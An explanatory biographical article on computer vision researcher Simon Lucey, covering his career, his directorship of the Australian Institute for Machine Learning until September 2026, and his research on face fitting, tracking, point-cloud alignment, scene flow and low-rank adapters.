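# Simon Lucey: computer vision researcher and former director of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning

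## Career, honours and present position

Simon Lucey is an Australian computer vision researcher and a part-time professor at Adelaide University. Since September 2026 he has also led a new AI venture that has no public name yet. He led the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML) from October 2020 until 7 September 2026, at first as one of two co-directors. AIML is a research institute of Adelaide University (before 2026, of the University of Adelaide). Many web pages still list him as AIML's director.

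Computer vision is the study of how machines extract information from images, video and other sensor data. Much of it now relies on neural networks, which are models made of layers of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts to fit data. Lucey entered the field before neural networks became dominant in it, working on programs that tracked a speaker's lips on video. He later worked on faces, 3D shape and motion, and self-driving cars, and in Adelaide he increasingly studied why neural networks behave as they do.

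### Queensland and Pittsburgh, to 2009

Lucey comes from Queensland and received his doctorate from the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in 2003. His topic, according to his author profile at The Conversation, was audio-visual speaker and speech recognition. This uses sound and video of the face to work out who is speaking and what they are saying. The movements of the mouth can help when the recording is noisy.

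Lucey's University of Adelaide staff profile, *Professor Simon Lucey*, lists several papers from those years. One from 2000 is about fast lip tracking, one from 2002 is about picking out the mouth by its colour, and one from 2003 is about finding facial features. He wrote the second and third with Sridha Sridharan and Vinod Chandran, his main collaborators in Queensland. Lucey and Sridharan were still publishing together in 2019, when they wrote about building a 3D model from a single image.

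After QUT, Lucey became a postdoctoral fellow in electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he worked chiefly with Tsuhan Chen. In 2005 he published a paper with Chen, Sridharan and Chandran on combining sound and video to recognise speakers, so the Brisbane work plainly continued in Pittsburgh for a while. Chen and Lucey then moved from studying lips to studying whole faces. Their 2007 and 2008 papers concern face verification, which means checking whether a face belongs to the claimed person, in the difficult case where the head has turned between one picture and the next.

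In 2005 Lucey joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where he was an assistant research professor until October 2009. During this period he began working with Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist who studies facial expression, and Jason Saragih. He wrote *The painful face* (2009), on recognising expressions of pain, with Cohn, and all three worked on tracking faces as they move and deform. A different researcher, P. Lucey, is the first author of a much-cited 2011 paper on detecting pain in video, which Simon Lucey co-authored.

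### CSIRO, Carnegie Mellon again and Argo AI

In late 2009 Lucey returned to Brisbane to work for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. He stayed until 2014, according to Keenihan's article *Prof Simon Lucey brings academic brilliance plus industry know-how*, which AIML published soon after hiring him. He led the CI2CV research group at CSIRO's ICT Centre. Saragih and Sridharan remained frequent co-authors. He also worked with Abhinav Dhall, Roland Goecke and Tom Gedeon, publishing a method for collecting large sets of facial expressions from films.

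Sources differ on Lucey's rank at CSIRO. His profile at The Conversation gives his title as "Senior Research Scientist", but the notes to a podcast interview, *Professor Simon Lucey, Director of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning*, give it as "the Principal Research Scientist". The profile dates from his time in the job, since it mentions as a coming event the 2013 International Conference on Computer Vision in Sydney, for which he was local arrangements chair. A later promotion would explain both titles, but the podcast's producers, writing years afterwards, may have got the title wrong.

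Lucey returned from CSIRO to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute as an associate research professor, bringing the CI2CV laboratory with him. The University of Adelaide says he spent over ten years as an academic at Carnegie Mellon, a total that must include both of his stays there. On his faculty page at the institute, he described his motive as a passion for discovering 'the "why?" behind "how?"' in AI, computer vision and machine learning. He listed his interests at the time as filter theory applied to vision, computer vision on mobile devices, and structure from motion, which recovers 3D shape from a series of 2D images.

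The work also had commercial uses. Keenihan mentions technology for trying on glasses virtually and a system for improving a basketball player's three-point shot, and says Lucey helped set up a research centre for autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon. The US government's National Science Foundation funded his American research, as did Facebook, Disney, Apple, Samsung, Adobe and Bosch.

During this second period in Pittsburgh, Lucey's co-authors were largely new. They included the students Chen-Hsuan Lin, Chaoyang Wang, Ming-Fang Chang and Calvin Murdock, and his colleagues Michael Kaess, László Jeni and Howie Choset. Some of these collaborations continued after he moved to Australia. He published with Jeni and Mosam Dabhi at a major computer vision conference as late as June 2024, and in 2026 he still held a courtesy appointment at the Robotics Institute.

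In 2017 Lucey took a second job at Argo AI, a self-driving car company with offices in Pittsburgh. Keenihan gives his title there as principal scientist, while the University of Adelaide gives it as principal research scientist. The university dates the post to 2017–2022, so it overlapped with his professorship at Carnegie Mellon and then, for up to two years, with his directorship in Adelaide. Through Argo he worked with James Hays, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on Argoverse, the company's dataset for 3D tracking and forecasting. Chang was the paper's first author, so Lucey's academic and industrial work shared people as well as subject matter.

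Anton van den Hengel, the founding director of AIML, told Keenihan that Lucey embodied "the new model for academics in AI", in which a researcher holds posts in a university and in industry at once. He said the arrangement was already standard in the United States and Europe because both sides benefited from it.

### Adelaide, 2020–2026

Lucey joined AIML in October 2020 as co-director alongside van den Hengel, although Adelaide University later stated that he had been director since 2020. By February 2024 his title was director, according to the University of Adelaide's *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024), a notice of his appointment to a group advising the federal government on AI. Van den Hengel stayed on, and in July 2026 Adelaide University's *Our people* listed him as chief scientist and founding director. The two men probably shared the job at first and Lucey later held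 it alone, but the date of the change is unclear.

The statement in the podcast notes that Lucey came to Adelaide "to set up" the institute is more clearly wrong, because the institute already existed. Lucey told Keenihan on arrival that AIML was "already established as a world leader", and he joined a co-director who had been there from the start.

The two directors, Lucey and van den Hengel, collaborated on research as well as administration. Their 2022 paper with Damien Teney and Ehsan Abbasnejad was about training a varied set of models to find ones that cope better with unfamiliar data. Most of Lucey's papers from Adelaide, however, were written with other people. Sameera Ramasinghe, Hemanth Saratchandran, Lachlan MacDonald and Shin-Fang Chng were frequent co-authors from 2022 onwards, usually on the mathematics of neural networks. Saratchandran came to AIML from pure mathematics, with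 a background in geometric analysis and topology.

From 2024 Lucey also directed the CommBank Centre for Foundational AI Research. AIML and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia established the centre that September as a five-year partnership, according to Adelaide University's *CommBank Centre for Foundational AI Research*. In May 2026 Lucey's website, *Foundations of Machine Learning and Vision*, listed both directorships and his professorship in the School of Computer Science and IT.

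### Honours and publication record

Lucey's earliest major award on record is an Australian Research Council Future Fellowship, which he held from 2009 to 2013. The council, a federal body, awards research grants by competition, and its Future Fellowships fund mid-career researchers for four years to pursue their own project at an Australian institution. Lucey was among the first recipients. The scheme's first round was in 2009, according to the University of Melbourne's *Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering Fellowship*, an article about two other researchers who won in the same year. The dates also match his move from Pittsburgh to Brisbane.

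In 2024 Lucey won the Alliance Award in Artificial Intelligence from AmCham, the American Chamber of Commerce in Australia. AmCham reports the award in *Winners for the 2024 Alliance Awards*, as does his employer, the University of Adelaide, in *2024 AmCham Alliance Award in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It is more a business prize than a scientific one. AmCham began the awards in 2021 to recognise people who will shape economic collaboration between Australia and the United States, and restricts them to leaders in the first two-thirds of their careers. The criteria include the work's relevance to the commercial growth of its sector. Google sponsored the AI category.

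Beyond these two, the record of personal honours is thin. The University of Adelaide refers to "various career awards" but names only the Future Fellowship. The Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML)'s *2023–2025 Research Outcomes and Impact* lists selected prizes won by many of Lucey's colleagues, including van den Hengel, but no individual prize for Lucey. It also omits the AmCham award, so it is a poor guide to what he has won. There is no sign of a fellowship in any of Australia's learned academies. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) hosted a talk by him in August 2025, and ATSE's *Why foundational AI matters!* (2025) introduces him as a professor and the director of AIML, without the letters FTSE that the academy's fellows put after their names. In November 2025 AIML congratulated him on an Australian Research Council Discovery Project,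 which is a research grant rather than an honour.

In January 2026, the University of Adelaide's profile of Lucey credited him with more than 300 publications, over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 58, meaning that 58 of his papers had at least 58 citations each. The university does not name the database behind these figures. They are probably older than January 2026, since AmCham was already crediting him with over 300 articles in 2024 and the newest papers on the university's list are from that year. The list also includes several papers twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper, so the number of distinct works may be lower than the total suggests. The Robotics Institute's list had 145 publications in April 2025, but it omits much of his Adelaide work.

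Citation counts for single papers are more reliable, because the university takes them from Scopus, a commercial citation database. His most cited journal article by that count, a 2011 paper with Saragih and Cohn on fitting deformable models to faces, has 693 citations. The Argoverse paper has 692, but it has many authors, so its count is weaker evidence of Lucey's own contribution.

### The departure from AIML

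Lucey stepped down as director on 7 September 2026. Adelaide University announced his departure two days later in *AIML Director steps down, moves into new venture* (2026), saying that he was leaving to lead a new AI venture and that an international search for a new director would begin.

Lucey remains at the university part-time as a professor in the School of Computer Science and Information Technology. He said this would let him keep supporting his current students and administering his existing grants, while watching the institute's progress "from a new vantage point".

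The university's announcement does not give the venture's name, product or investors. Mark Hutchinson, the university's pro vice chancellor for research performance, praised the venture as an example of turning AI research into "high-growth technology ventures" while keeping the talent at the university. That suggests the company grew out of Lucey's research, but Hutchinson did not say whether the university owns a share of it or has licensed anything to it. As of early December 2026, the venture's name and backers were not publicly known, nor was any successor to Lucey at AIML.

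The venture is separate from Sovereign Australia AI, though the two could easily be confused because Lucey has publicly argued for sovereign AI capability. Troy Neilson and Simon Kriss founded Sovereign Australia AI, which launched in September 2025 (Technology Decisions, *Ethics-driven Australian AI venture launches with largest local AI infrastructure*, 2025), a year before Lucey left AIML.

His position at the CommBank Centre is also uncertain. Adelaide University's staff directory entry, *Prof Simon Lucey*, still listed him as its director in April 2026, and the five-year partnership runs until 2029. The September announcement does not mention the centre. Lucey's remark about existing grants might cover it, but because the centre is built on a partnership between the bank and AIML, it could just as well pass to the institute's next director.

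## Research on faces, tracking and 3D vision

Much of Lucey's vision research deals with finding the movement or deformation that makes one image or shape match another. Vision researchers call this registration or alignment, in a sense unrelated to AI alignment. A program that follows a face through a video has to do this for every frame, and a self-driving car has to do it to work out what moved between two laser scans.

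The classic method for aligning images is Lucas–Kanade, which Bruce Lucas and Takeo Kanade published in 1981. It starts with a template, a second image and a rough guess at how the second image has moved. The program compares the template and the image pixel by pixel, then uses the image gradient (how fast the brightness changes from one pixel to the next) to estimate how a small movement would change each difference. This gives a least-squares problem with a direct solution, which the program uses to move the image. It repeats these steps until the movements become negligible. The estimate only holds for small movements, so a bad first guess can lead to a wrong answer.

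Lucey returned to this algorithm several times. The University of Adelaide lists a 2013 article on a version that uses the Fourier transform, a 2018 paper on a neural-network version for tracking, and a 2019 paper that extends the algorithm to 3D shapes.

### Fitting a model to a face

In *Deformable Model Fitting by Regularized Landmark Mean-Shift* (2011), Saragih, Lucey and Cohn proposed a way for a program to mark the corners of the eyes, the bridge of the nose, the chin and several dozen other landmarks on a photograph of a face. The paper became Lucey's most cited journal article. They had presented an earlier form of the method in 2009, in *Face Alignment through Subspace Constrained Mean-Shifts*.

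The inputs are the photograph, the face's rough position and size from an ordinary face detector, and a shape model. The shape model is built from faces with hand-marked landmarks and consists of an average face and a set of typical ways faces differ from it, so a short list of numbers describes any plausible face. Fitting means finding the numbers that match the photograph.

A separate detector for each landmark examines 11-by-11-pixel patches at every position in a small window around the current guess, and estimates the probability that the landmark is there. The resulting probability maps are often ambiguous because a small patch contains little information. For example, a patch on the edge of the chin looks much like others along that edge. Earlier methods simplified each map before using it. One kept only the highest point, another (which Lucey had co-written) replaced the map with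 a single smooth hill, and a third used a few hills. Saragih and colleagues kept the whole map, with a small hill at every position in the window.

Mean-shift then moves each landmark uphill. The program replaces the landmark's position with a weighted average of all the positions in the window, giving more weight to those that have a high score and lie close to the current guess. Left alone, each landmark would climb to its own peak and the result might not look like a face. The program therefore looks for the change to the shape model that comes closest to producing all these moves at once:

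Δp = J⁺ (x′ − x)

Here x holds the current landmark positions, x′ the positions after mean-shift, and Δp the change in the shape model's numbers. The matrix J describes how the landmarks move when each number changes, and its pseudo-inverse J⁺ gives the least-squares answer. The program alternates between the two steps until the fit stops changing. The hills start out wide so that minor peaks merge and are less likely to trap the search. They are then narrowed in stages to make the fit more accurate.

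In 2009 Saragih and colleagues tested the method on two collections, one of 762 photographs of 339 people and one of 2,360 photographs of 295 people, never training and testing on the same person. It was more accurate overall than the three alternatives. It took about 120 milliseconds per face, compared with 84 to 98 for the two simplest methods and more than 2,300 for the one with a handful of hills. On a video of about 5,000 frames, the new method had the best results of the four, and the handful-of-hills method lost the face at around frame 4,200 and did not recover.

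These pictures were fairly easy because both collections showed faces from the front, and one contained only neutral expressions. For more varied photographs, Saragih and colleagues showed examples of successful fits but gave no error figures. The 2011 article added a way of handling partly hidden faces. The approach predates the dominance of neural networks in face analysis, so its accuracy is now of historical interest. The "P. Lucey" on several face papers from these years is Patrick Lucey.

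### Tracking an object against its background

Unlike a face fitter, a general-purpose tracker has no model of the object it follows. It receives a box around the object in the first frame of a video and has to find the object in every later frame. Lucey worked on trackers that use correlation filters, which are small grids of weights that a program slides over the image. The program learns the weights so that the response is high on the object and low everywhere else.

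Correlation filters are fast because the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, lets them be learned with little computation. One early filter ran at about 700 frames per second. But this method treats the image patch as if its opposite edges joined up, so the training examples of "not the object" are copies of the object itself, shifted sideways with the overflow wrapped round to the other side. These copies don't look like real images and don't train the filter to tell the object from the street or crowd behind it, so the tracker can drift onto anything in the background that looks similar.

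Kiani Galoogahi, Fagg and Lucey (2017), in *Learning Background-Aware Correlation Filters for Visual Tracking*, trained the filter on real background instead. The program chooses the filter h that makes this quantity as small as possible:

E(h) = ½ Σⱼ ( yⱼ − Σₖ hₖᵀ P xₖ[j] )² + ½ λ Σₖ ‖hₖ‖²

The image x has several channels, numbered k, which record the directions of edges rather than raw brightness. The term xₖ[j] is one channel of a large image area shifted by j positions, and P crops out a central piece the size of the filter. Cropping after every possible shift yields all the patches in the area. The desired response yⱼ is high for the patch that contains the object and near zero for background patches, so the first sum penalises wrong responses to either kind of patch. The last term, weighted by λ, keeps the filter's values small so that the filter does not fit the training patches too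 closely.

Cropping complicates the Fourier shortcut, so Kiani Galoogahi and colleagues split the problem in two, solving one part using pixels and the other using waves, and alternated between them. More than two rounds made little difference to accuracy. After finding the object in a new frame, the tracker blends a little of the object's current appearance into the model so that the filter adapts as the object turns or the light changes.

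They compared trackers on three collections of videos. A prediction counted as a success if the predicted and true boxes shared more than half of the total area they covered. The speeds below are for an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

| Tracker | Image features | Average success rate | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-aware filter | Hand-designed | 76.0% | 35.3 |
| SRDCF | Hand-designed | 70.0% | 3.8 |
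| Staple | Hand-designed | 68.4% | 48.3 |
| KCF | Hand-designed | 54.1% | 173.4 |
| CCOT | Neural network | 77.8% | 0.2 |
| DeepSRDCF | Neural network | 72.9% | 0.4 |

Kiani Galoogahi and colleagues round the speed up to about 40 frames per second in their introduction. CCOT, the tracker closest to the background-aware filter in accuracy, did better on 41 videos of one collection, worse on 37 and the same on 23, but ran more than 100 times slower. In a further test on 60 difficult videos, the background-aware filter drew the most accurate boxes but lost the object nearly twice as often as CCOT, and more often than SRDCF or Staple.

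On the computers of 2017, the main reason to use the filter was therefore that it needed less computation. Neural networks were already slightly more accurate, and Lucey's next tracker, Deep-LK (2018), combined a neural network with Lucas–Kanade alignment.

The virtual glasses and the basketball aid that Keenihan mentions fit this line of research, since the glasses have to stay in place as the head turns and the basketball aid presumably has to follow the player or the ball. But Keenihan doesn't name the companies or methods behind the products, so a link to these papers is a guess.

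### Matching 3D shapes

Self-driving cars carry laser scanners (LiDAR), which record the surfaces around them as sets of 3D points called point clouds. The usual way to align two point clouds is iterative closest point (ICP). It pairs each point with the nearest point in the other cloud, calculates the movement that best brings the pairs together, and repeats. The pairing is slow for large clouds, and wrong pairs at the start can lead to a wrong alignment.

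Lucas–Kanade alignment works without pairs, but it needs an image gradient, which cannot be calculated directly from a point cloud because there is no grid of neighbouring pixels. In *PointNetLK*, Aoki, Goforth and colleagues (2019) addressed this by using PointNet, an existing neural network that turns a point cloud into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). PointNet passes every point through the same small network and then takes the maximum or average over all the points, so the length of the vector does not depend on their order or number. Aoki and colleagues treated the resulting vector of 1,024 numbers as if it were an image.

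Call the fixed cloud T, the cloud that has to move S, and the PointNet vector φ. The program first nudges T very slightly in each of six ways, three rotations and three shifts, and records how φ(T) changes. Each change, divided by the size of the nudge, becomes one column of a matrix J, which takes the place of the image gradient. The program then calculates

ξ = J⁺ [ φ(S) − φ(T) ]

where the six numbers in ξ describe a rotation and a shift. It applies that movement to S, recalculates φ(S), and repeats until ξ is almost zero. The final answer combines all the movements. J depends only on T, so the program calculates it once. The formula has the same form as the update for faces: in both, a pseudo-inverse turns a mismatch into a least-squares estimate of the next move.

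Training adjusts PointNet's weights so that the loop ends at the correct alignment. The alignment procedure is fixed, and the network only has to learn a useful summary of shapes. Aoki and colleagues credit this for the method's success on unfamiliar objects. They trained it on computer models from 20 categories, such as aeroplanes, and it accurately aligned objects from 20 other categories.

They also tried the Stanford bunny, a standard 3D test shape quite unlike the training data. In their reported comparison, PointNetLK's rotation error was 0.2 degrees after 0.2 seconds. Go-ICP, which searches for the best overall alignment instead of improving a first guess, reached 0.18 degrees but took 81 seconds. Plain ICP's error was 175.5 degrees, almost a half turn.

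Some of the other comparisons favoured PointNetLK. Aoki and colleagues stopped both methods after ten iterations in their main tests, which helps the one that converges faster. When they measured how computing time grows with the number of points, they ran ICP without the search index that can speed up its pairing of points, explaining that some applications cannot use one.

Real scans are also harder to align than complete computer models, because a scanner records only the near side of an object. PointNetLK beat ICP on such partial views only after training on them, and it handled noisy points only when PointNet averaged over the points instead of taking the maximum. Most of the tests used around 1,000 points per shape.

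Other researchers took up the method, and the University of Adelaide lists 544 Scopus citations for it. Xueqian Li, Jhony Kaesemodel Pontes and Lucey wrote a direct follow-up, *PointNetLK Revisited* (2020). *FPGA-Accelerated Correspondence-free Point Cloud Registration with PointNet Features* (2024) runs this type of alignment on reconfigurable chips to speed it up, and includes PointNetLK in its comparisons.

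### Argoverse and scene flow

Judging by his publication list, the main public product of Lucey's years at Argo AI is *Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of driving data with detailed maps. It was released for 3D tracking, which means following nearby objects from moment to moment, and forecasting, which means predicting where they will go next.

Lucey and his co-authors later used Argoverse for a third task, scene flow, or estimating the 3D movement of every point between one laser scan and the next. They drew 2,691 training examples and 212 test examples from it. Each test scan has 30,000 to 70,000 points. Argoverse has no official record of the true movements, so they estimated these by another procedure, and the accuracy figures are only as reliable as those estimates.

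Scene flow is harder than aligning a single rigid object because cars, cyclists and pedestrians all move differently, and the scanner moves too. If every point can move independently, countless sets of movements fit the two scans equally well, and a program needs a way to choose among them. Most methods in 2021 used neural networks that had learned typical movements from large datasets. Real labelled examples were scarce, so the training data was mostly synthetic, and the networks did badly on scans of real streets.

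Li, Kaesemodel Pontes and Lucey (2021), in *Neural Scene Flow Prior*, did without training data. For each pair of scans, A and B, they started with a new network g with random weights Θ. The network takes the position of a point p and outputs its movement. The program then adjusts the weights to minimise

Σ D( p + g(p; Θ), B )

where the sum runs over all the points p in A, and D is the squared distance from the moved point to the nearest point in B. In practice the program measures distances in both directions. It also fits a second network that has to carry the points back to where they began. Most fits settled in fewer than 1,000 rounds of adjustment.

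The formula does not explicitly require neighbouring points to move together. Li and colleagues suspect that the network's structure has this effect, because small networks of this kind tend to produce smooth changes from place to place. Theirs had about 116,000 weights, roughly a tenth as many as a leading trained network. They support the idea with experiments but do not prove it.

The table gives the share of points whose estimated movement was within 5 centimetres or 5% of the reference answer, using 2,048 points per scan. The graph method, which Kaesemodel Pontes, Hays and Lucey published in 2020, also needs no training but links neighbouring points explicitly.

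| Dataset | Best trained network | Graph method | Neural Scene Flow Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingThings3D (synthetic) | 29.1% | 16.6% | 19.2% |
| KITTI (real driving) | 29.9% | 63.6% | 81.7% |
| nuScenes (real driving) | 7.6% | 20.1% | 35.2% |
| Argoverse (real driving) | 9.8% | 25.2% | 38.4% |

The trained networks scored higher only on the synthetic scenes they had trained on. Their weaker results on real streets partly reflect the test conditions. The PointPWC-Net paper had used four times as many points and ignored everything beyond 35 metres, whereas Li and colleagues included points up to 85 metres away, where scans are sparse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this lowered PointPWC-Net's scores. With complete scans, their own method reached 86.0% on Argoverse, but each pair of scans took 84 seconds. It could also go wrong where one object hid another, because the nearest point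 in the second scan might then belong to something else.

Because it was slow, the method was limited to work that didn't need immediate results, such as merging ten successive scans into one denser scan. In *Fast Neural Scene Flow*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) traced the delay to the repeated search for nearest points. A simpler network only doubled the speed of scene flow, though it made a comparable image task 118 times faster. The researchers divided the space into 10-centimetre cells and calculated in advance the distance from each cell to the nearest point in the second scan. The program could then look up distances in this table, called a distance transform, instead of searching for them.

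On complete Argoverse scans the time fell from 8.4 seconds to 0.51, and on the denser scans of the Waymo Open dataset it fell from 18.4 seconds to 0.58. The slower times are for a version of the original method that Li and colleagues had already streamlined. Accuracy was similar or better. With 8,192 points the method took about 0.12 seconds, close to the speed of a fast trained network.

These averages include stationary objects such as parked cars and walls. In a separate Argoverse test, Li and colleagues removed the car's own motion and scored only the moving points. 35% of the estimates were accurate, compared with 80% in the main test. A slower competing method had a smaller average error on the same points. The failures Li and colleagues show include false movement in the background and slow cars that the program treated as stationary. Moving objects matter most for self-driving, so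 the 35% figure is arguably more informative.

Lucey continued to work on scene flow. *Re-Evaluating LiDAR Scene Flow for Autonomous Driving* (Chodosh, Ramanan and Lucey, 2023) reassessed methods in the field, and the computer science bibliography dblp also lists *Multi-Body Neural Scene Flow* and *Fast Kernel Scene Flow* among his papers.

By 2025 other groups had developed newer methods. DoGFlow (2025) trains without human labels, guided by Doppler measurements of speed from another type of sensor. It cites Neural Scene Flow Prior alongside several recent alternatives. ZeroFlow (2023) trains a fast network on the output of a slower method, an approach Li and colleagues suggested in 2021 for cases where speed matters more than robustness. Floxels (2025) estimates the movements with a grid of small cubes, also without labelled data.

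## Directing AIML and research on efficient learning

AIML was less than three years old when Lucey joined, but the University of Adelaide had built it around an established computer vision centre, the Australian Centre for Visual Technologies. The state government put A$7.1 million into founding the institute, including A$1.5 million for defence research, according to the university's *New research institute for machine learning* (2017). In return, the state was to receive at least 18,000 hours of research on government projects over five years, iTnews reported in *Adelaide to open a machine learning institute*.

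The institute started in early 2018. In February 2020 it opened its present premises at Lot Fourteen, an innovation district on the site of the old Royal Adelaide Hospital. It became part of Adelaide University when the University of Adelaide merged with the University of South Australia in 2026.

### Growth, funding and who led what

Eight months before Lucey arrived, AIML had created 60 jobs and had 70 research students, according to the district's own news page, Lot Fourteen (2020). By May 2024 it had more than 200 members, according to the University of Adelaide's *AIML receives state government funding boost* (2024). An undated profile by Science & Technology Australia, probably written between those dates, gives more than 160. The institute grew by roughly half between 2020 and 2024, although "members" may include people whom the 2020 figures left out.

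Most of the later figures come from the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's own report on 2023–2025, published in April 2026 with an introduction by Lucey. According to the report, members published 278 papers in 2023, 302 in 2024 and 109 in 2025 up to September. The last figure is low even for nine months, perhaps because new papers take time to appear in such lists. The share of women and non-binary people among the members rose from 21% to 27%.

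Four large programmes started around or after Lucey's arrival, and he personally headed one of them.

| Programme | Sum | Funders | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Augmented Reasoning | $20 million | Federal government | Anton van den Hengel |
| Industrial AI program | $12 million | State government, university | Not named |
| CommBank Centre | $6 million | Commonwealth Bank | Simon Lucey |
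| Responsible AI Research Centre | $20 million | CSIRO, state government, university | Javen Shi |

A speaker biography that ATSE published in August 2025 says AIML secured more than $100 million during Lucey's directorship, but gives no breakdown. The four programmes add up to $58 million. AIML also credits researchers at the Centre for Augmented Reasoning with over $35 million in grants, which would bring the total to $93 million if none of that money overlaps with the rest. The claim is therefore plausible for the institute as a whole, but it does not show how much Lucey raised himself. AIML's report gives the new investment for 2024 as "over $40M" in one place and "more than $33 million" in another, while the three programmes launched that year add up to $38 million.

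Lucey must have had little to do with winning the money for the Centre for Augmented Reasoning. The federal government announced the funding in a budget after lobbying by Rex Patrick, an independent senator, according to InnovationAus' *University of Adelaide opens new AI centre*. AIML dates the centre to 2020, the year Lucey arrived, while AICD, the Australian Institute of Company Directors, dates it to 2021. The dates probably differ because the centre was announced before it opened. The centre worked on AI that combines pattern recognition with reasoning, and it supported 36 postdoctoral researchers and 12 PhD students. AIML also says the centre's members contributed to over 2,000 publications. At its 2024 rate, the whole institute would need more than six years to produce that many, so the count must include work from outside the centre.

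The Responsible AI Research Centre, launched in December 2024, is a joint venture between AIML, the state government and Data61, CSIRO's data science arm. Data61 contributes expertise in software engineering, and AIML in machine learning. The centre studies misinformation, the safety of AI in the physical world, diversity in AI, and systems that can explain their actions.

The Industrial AI program gives small South Australian companies time with AIML's engineers instead of cash. One of them, Cropify, worked with the engineers on software that grades lentils from images. The software assesses a standard sample in about 90 seconds, compared with 24 minutes by hand. Lucey said in May 2024 that AIML had worked with more than 35 businesses since its founding, so this kind of work began well before the program.

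### The CommBank Centre

The CommBank Centre for Foundational AI Research was closer to Lucey's own research. "Foundational AI" is his term for research into why modern AI methods work and how to reduce the data and energy they need. The Commonwealth Bank's $6 million over five years comes to about $1.2 million a year. AIML describes the sum as the largest investment in AI by any company in Australia, a claim that is believable only if it refers to company funding for university research.

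The bank wants better fraud detection and more personalised services, and expects its engineers to be among the first to use new methods. The centre recruits postdoctoral researchers and PhD students to work with both the university and the bank. Adelaide University lists three research themes: bias and trust, reasoning and forecasting, and models that need less memory and computing power. Besides Lucey, the researchers include van den Hengel, Saratchandran, Yuanhong Chen and Mahalakshmi Sabanayagam.

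The centre's output is hard to measure because, for a full list of publications, it refers readers to its researchers' Google Scholar profiles, which also include their other work. AIML repeats a November 2024 press report that the bank's investment had paid for itself in three weeks, but does not explain how. Three weeks is too short for a new research programme to produce much, so any savings probably came from earlier work or from advice to the bank.

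### Getting more from small matrices

One line of Lucey's research that fits the centre's third theme predates the centre. He and his colleagues released the first version of *Efficient Learning with Sine-Activated Low-Rank Matrices* (Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) in March 2024 and later published the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference.

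Most of a neural network's weights are in large matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million entries. To save space, a program can instead store two thin matrices, A with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and B with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and multiply them to get a full-size matrix. Together, A and B have only 65,536 entries.

The drawback is that the product AB cannot have a rank above 8, however large the matrix is, so it can only express simple patterns. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Ji and colleagues multiply every entry of AB by a fixed number ω and take the sine of the result, which usually raises the rank without adding anything to store.

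For example, multiplying the column (1, 2) by the row (1, 2) gives a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). The second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1 and the determinant, 1 × 4 − 2 × 2, is zero. Taking the sine of each entry (with ω = 1 and angles in radians) gives rows of about (0.84, 0.91) and (0.91, −0.76). The determinant is now about −1.46, so neither row is a multiple of the other and the rank is 2. The program still stores only the original column and row.

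Ordinary rank counts a row as independent even if it is almost a copy of another, so the researchers use a more gradual measure, stable rank:

SR(M) = ‖M‖² / σ²

Here ‖M‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries, and σ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. In the example, the stable rank rises from 1 to about 1.87, close to the maximum of 2. If ω is tiny, the sine hardly changes the pattern of the matrix, because the sine of a small number is almost the number itself. A large ω spreads the entries over many cycles of the sine wave, which breaks up the simple pattern.

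However, a higher rank does not give the program more freedom, because the same 65,536 numbers still determine the whole matrix. The sine replaces one limited set of matrices with another, and experiments are needed to show whether the new set is more useful.

The main use is fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a trained model to a new task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the standard economical method, leaves the original weights W alone and learns only a low-rank change. With the sine, the adapted weights are

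W + sin(ωAB) / γ

where γ is a fixed number that keeps the change to a suitable size. The sine version needs some extra computation during training. Ordinary LoRA can multiply the input by one thin matrix and then the other, but the sine version has to build the full matrix first.

In *Compressing Sine-Activated Low-Rank Adapters through Post-Training Quantization*, Gordon, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on Meta's Llama 3 8B language model. They trained it on 15,000 examples of commonsense reasoning and tested it on eight sets of questions. They also quantized the adapters (the learned changes), storing each number in fewer bits. The table gives average accuracy for different ranks of AB.

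| Rank | LoRA, 16 bits | Sine, 16 bits | LoRA, 5 bits | Sine, 5 bits | LoRA, 2 bits | Sine, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.7% | 72.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 73.7% |
| 4 | 76.5% | 78.5% | 75.6% | 76.1% | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| 8 | 78.0% | 78.8% | 76.7% | 78.1% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| 16 | 79.0% | 78.9% | 78.6% | 78.8% | 77.3% | 77.9% |

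At the usual 16-bit precision, the sine helped most at rank 4 and made no real difference at rank 16. It did slightly worse than plain LoRA at rank 1, although according to a caption in the paper it did better at every rank and precision. The sine helped compressed adapters more consistently. At rank 8, the 5-bit sine version matched 16-bit LoRA and took up 9.1 megabytes instead of 27.1. Averaged across ranks, the sine version needed 28% to 42% less memory than LoRA for the same accuracy, depending on the precision.

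Gordon and colleagues explain this with a theorem about stable rank. Rounding a matrix cannot change its stable rank much if the rounding errors are small compared with the matrix. A compressed low-rank adapter therefore stays low-rank, and taking the sine after rounding can still raise its stable rank.

The results for images were less favourable at very low precision. The researchers adapted CLIP, a model that links images with text, to 11 image classification tasks. The sine version beat LoRA by about one percentage point at most at 3 bits and above, but did worse at 1 and 2 bits for every rank they tried. At rank 16 and 1 bit, it scored 68.3%, against 72.9% for LoRA. This is probably because multiplying by a large ω also magnifies the rounding errors.

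These savings apply to the adapter, not the model, which has 8 billion weights and takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. They matter mainly to someone who stores many adapters for the same model or sends them to many users. Gordon, Ji and colleagues emphasise this use in the version of *SineLoRA∆* published at AAAI, a major AI conference.

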